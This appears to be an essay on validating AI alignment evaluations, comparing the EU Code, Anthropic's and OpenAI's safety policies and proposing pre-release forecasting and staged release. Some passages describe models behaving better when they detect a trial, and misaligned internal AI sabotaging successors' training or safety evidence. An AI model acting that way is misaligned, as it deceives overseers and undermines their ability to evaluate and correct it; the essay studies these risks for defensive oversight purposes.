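The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", which means that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may demonstrate this by describing the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. They don't have to compare earlier scores with what later happened.

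Two other provisions come closer to requiring such a comparison. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments, and Samwald and colleagues give the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. Developers must also update their report on a model if something happens that materially undermines the external validity of its evaluations. A developer could satisfy the first provision by recording its forecasts and widening its margin when they prove inaccurate, although the Code doesn't specify how to do this.

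Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its reporting timetable mainly on capability and risk. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its public risk analyses, it publishes a separate analysis. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

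These rules determine when Anthropic must publish a new analysis. Anthropic can still test every release, as it does in its system cards. But the rules would not require a separate analysis on release for a successor that was trained very differently from its predecessor but was no more capable. That is a weakness for alignment evaluations, because a change in training can make a test misleading without making the model more capable.

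Anthropic's policy requires evidence about each model's behaviour, including alignment evaluations, but does not separately require Anthropic to show that those evaluations still predict behaviour. When Anthropic reviews past reports, it must discuss changes in its safeguards, decisions to use models internally and missed safety goals, but it need not check whether earlier evaluations predicted what happened. Anthropic wants its external reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead, but the policy requires external review only in certain cases.

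A numerical rule for similarity is hard to apply, as Anthropic found with an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to allow for a model's further growth after testing. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

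OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI runs a set of evaluations on covered models before deployment, and the framework's account of risk assessment includes no exemption for models that resemble earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that these evaluations measure proxies for risk. It considers the "methodological robustness" of the results, which could include evidence of validity, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk.

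A second OpenAI policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the policy doesn't discuss its capability evaluations in detail. OpenAI lets its internal safety group recommend further evaluation before a release, though. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this policy in August 2026.

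Developers' policies have long focused on capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy in its original review of August 2024 used capability thresholds and committed the developer to testing whether models were approaching them. These commitments help ensure that developers test new models, but a developer can meet them with a test that no longer works. A modest improvement would be to require developers to state briefly, with each alignment evaluation, which earlier models they validated it on, how well it predicted those models' behaviour, and why it should predict the new model's behaviour equally well.

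### What to record before release and check afterwards

Before release, the developer should record its forecast for each behaviour and fix the details that would otherwise let it reinterpret the result:

- the exact version of the model, with its system prompt, tools and safeguards
- the grader's version and instructions, with its estimated error rates
- the conversations or tasks that the developer will sample, and over what period
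- the predecessor's rates, which serve as a forecast of no change
- the size of error that would make the developer abandon the evaluation for this kind of claim

The last item has to allow for chance. Suppose the developer forecasts 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, plans to check 100,000, and will abandon the evaluation if the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or more. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the developer will abandon the evaluation by chance about 1% of the time. For a behaviour correctly forecast at 2 cases per 100,000, that risk rises to about 55%, because any count other than 2 or 3 differs from the forecast by at least a factor of two. The developer would need to check a million conversations to bring the risk back down to about 1%.

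If each behaviour has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a developer that tracks 20 behaviours has nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore decide in advance how many failures it will tolerate, and whether some behaviours are serious enough that a single failure counts.

After release, the developer runs the same grader on a random sample of real use and has people check what it flags. It should also have people read some unflagged outputs and check incident reports, because the grader may be worse at catching the successor's misbehaviour than the previous model's. It can then compare the evaluation's forecasts with a forecast of no change, which was hard to beat for GPT-5.4.

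A developer that acts on a forecast can make it harder to test. If an evaluation predicts frequent cheating and the developer blocks the tools that made it possible, a low rate of cheating after release doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The developer could make a new forecast that accounts for the safeguard, or count blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

Each validation result, good or bad, becomes part of the evidence for the next model. If a developer abandons an evaluation, it should record the failure and the reason for it. Otherwise the remaining evaluations will all have good records, partly because the developer left out the ones that failed. A replacement evaluation starts with no reference models, so the developer should try it on old models whose behaviour is already known.

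### When a check after release comes too late

One objection is that checking a forecast after release doesn't protect against severe harm. A model could help cause a disaster in its first week, and better forecasts for later models wouldn't undo it. The objection matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

Defenders of such checks can reply that release need not happen all at once. The EU Code gives, as one example of a safeguard, limiting a model to vetted users at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar sequence in which the company's models stay in sandboxes during research. OpenAI then tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its staff use them, before offering them to the public. Developers can use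 each stage to test the forecasts that the next one depends on.

Developers can also make forecasts for internal deployment. OpenAI replayed 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to simulate internal use of coding agents based on GPT-5.5. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 showed more misalignment than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A developer that learns this before giving the model to its staff can restrict the model's permissions or monitor it more closely.

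Staged release limits the harm from a wrong forecast, but it doesn't remove the problem of rare events. After *n* clean sessions, rates up to about 3/*n* remain possible. If the next stage is ten times as large, it could contain as many as 30 cases without contradicting the earlier result. Even if the developer only doubles the total number of sessions each time, the next stage could contain about three. Three cases may be acceptable if the model deletes files that staff can restore from a backup, but not if it attacks a power grid.

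Early users may also differ from later ones. Employees mostly use a model for their own kind of work, and vetted customers probably make fewer malicious requests than the public. A model might also detect that it is in a restricted trial and behave better during it. A developer that moves from one stage to the next is therefore again relying on evidence from a different setting, although the model is the same.

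For some threats, internal deployment is the dangerous stage. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI probably applies most to systems used extensively inside AI companies. Such systems could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Yet Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind. The company may well assess the model earlier in private, but outsiders wouldn't know about the risk until the model had been in use for some time.

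The reply therefore works for harms that build up gradually or that the developer can reverse, since these give the developer time to notice a bad forecast and stop. It doesn't work for harm that a single action could cause, which requires safeguards that would still work if the evaluation were wrong, such as denying the model access to critical systems or requiring a person to approve each irreversible action. The developer should remove these safeguards only when it has much stronger evidence than a good score and a good record on earlier models.
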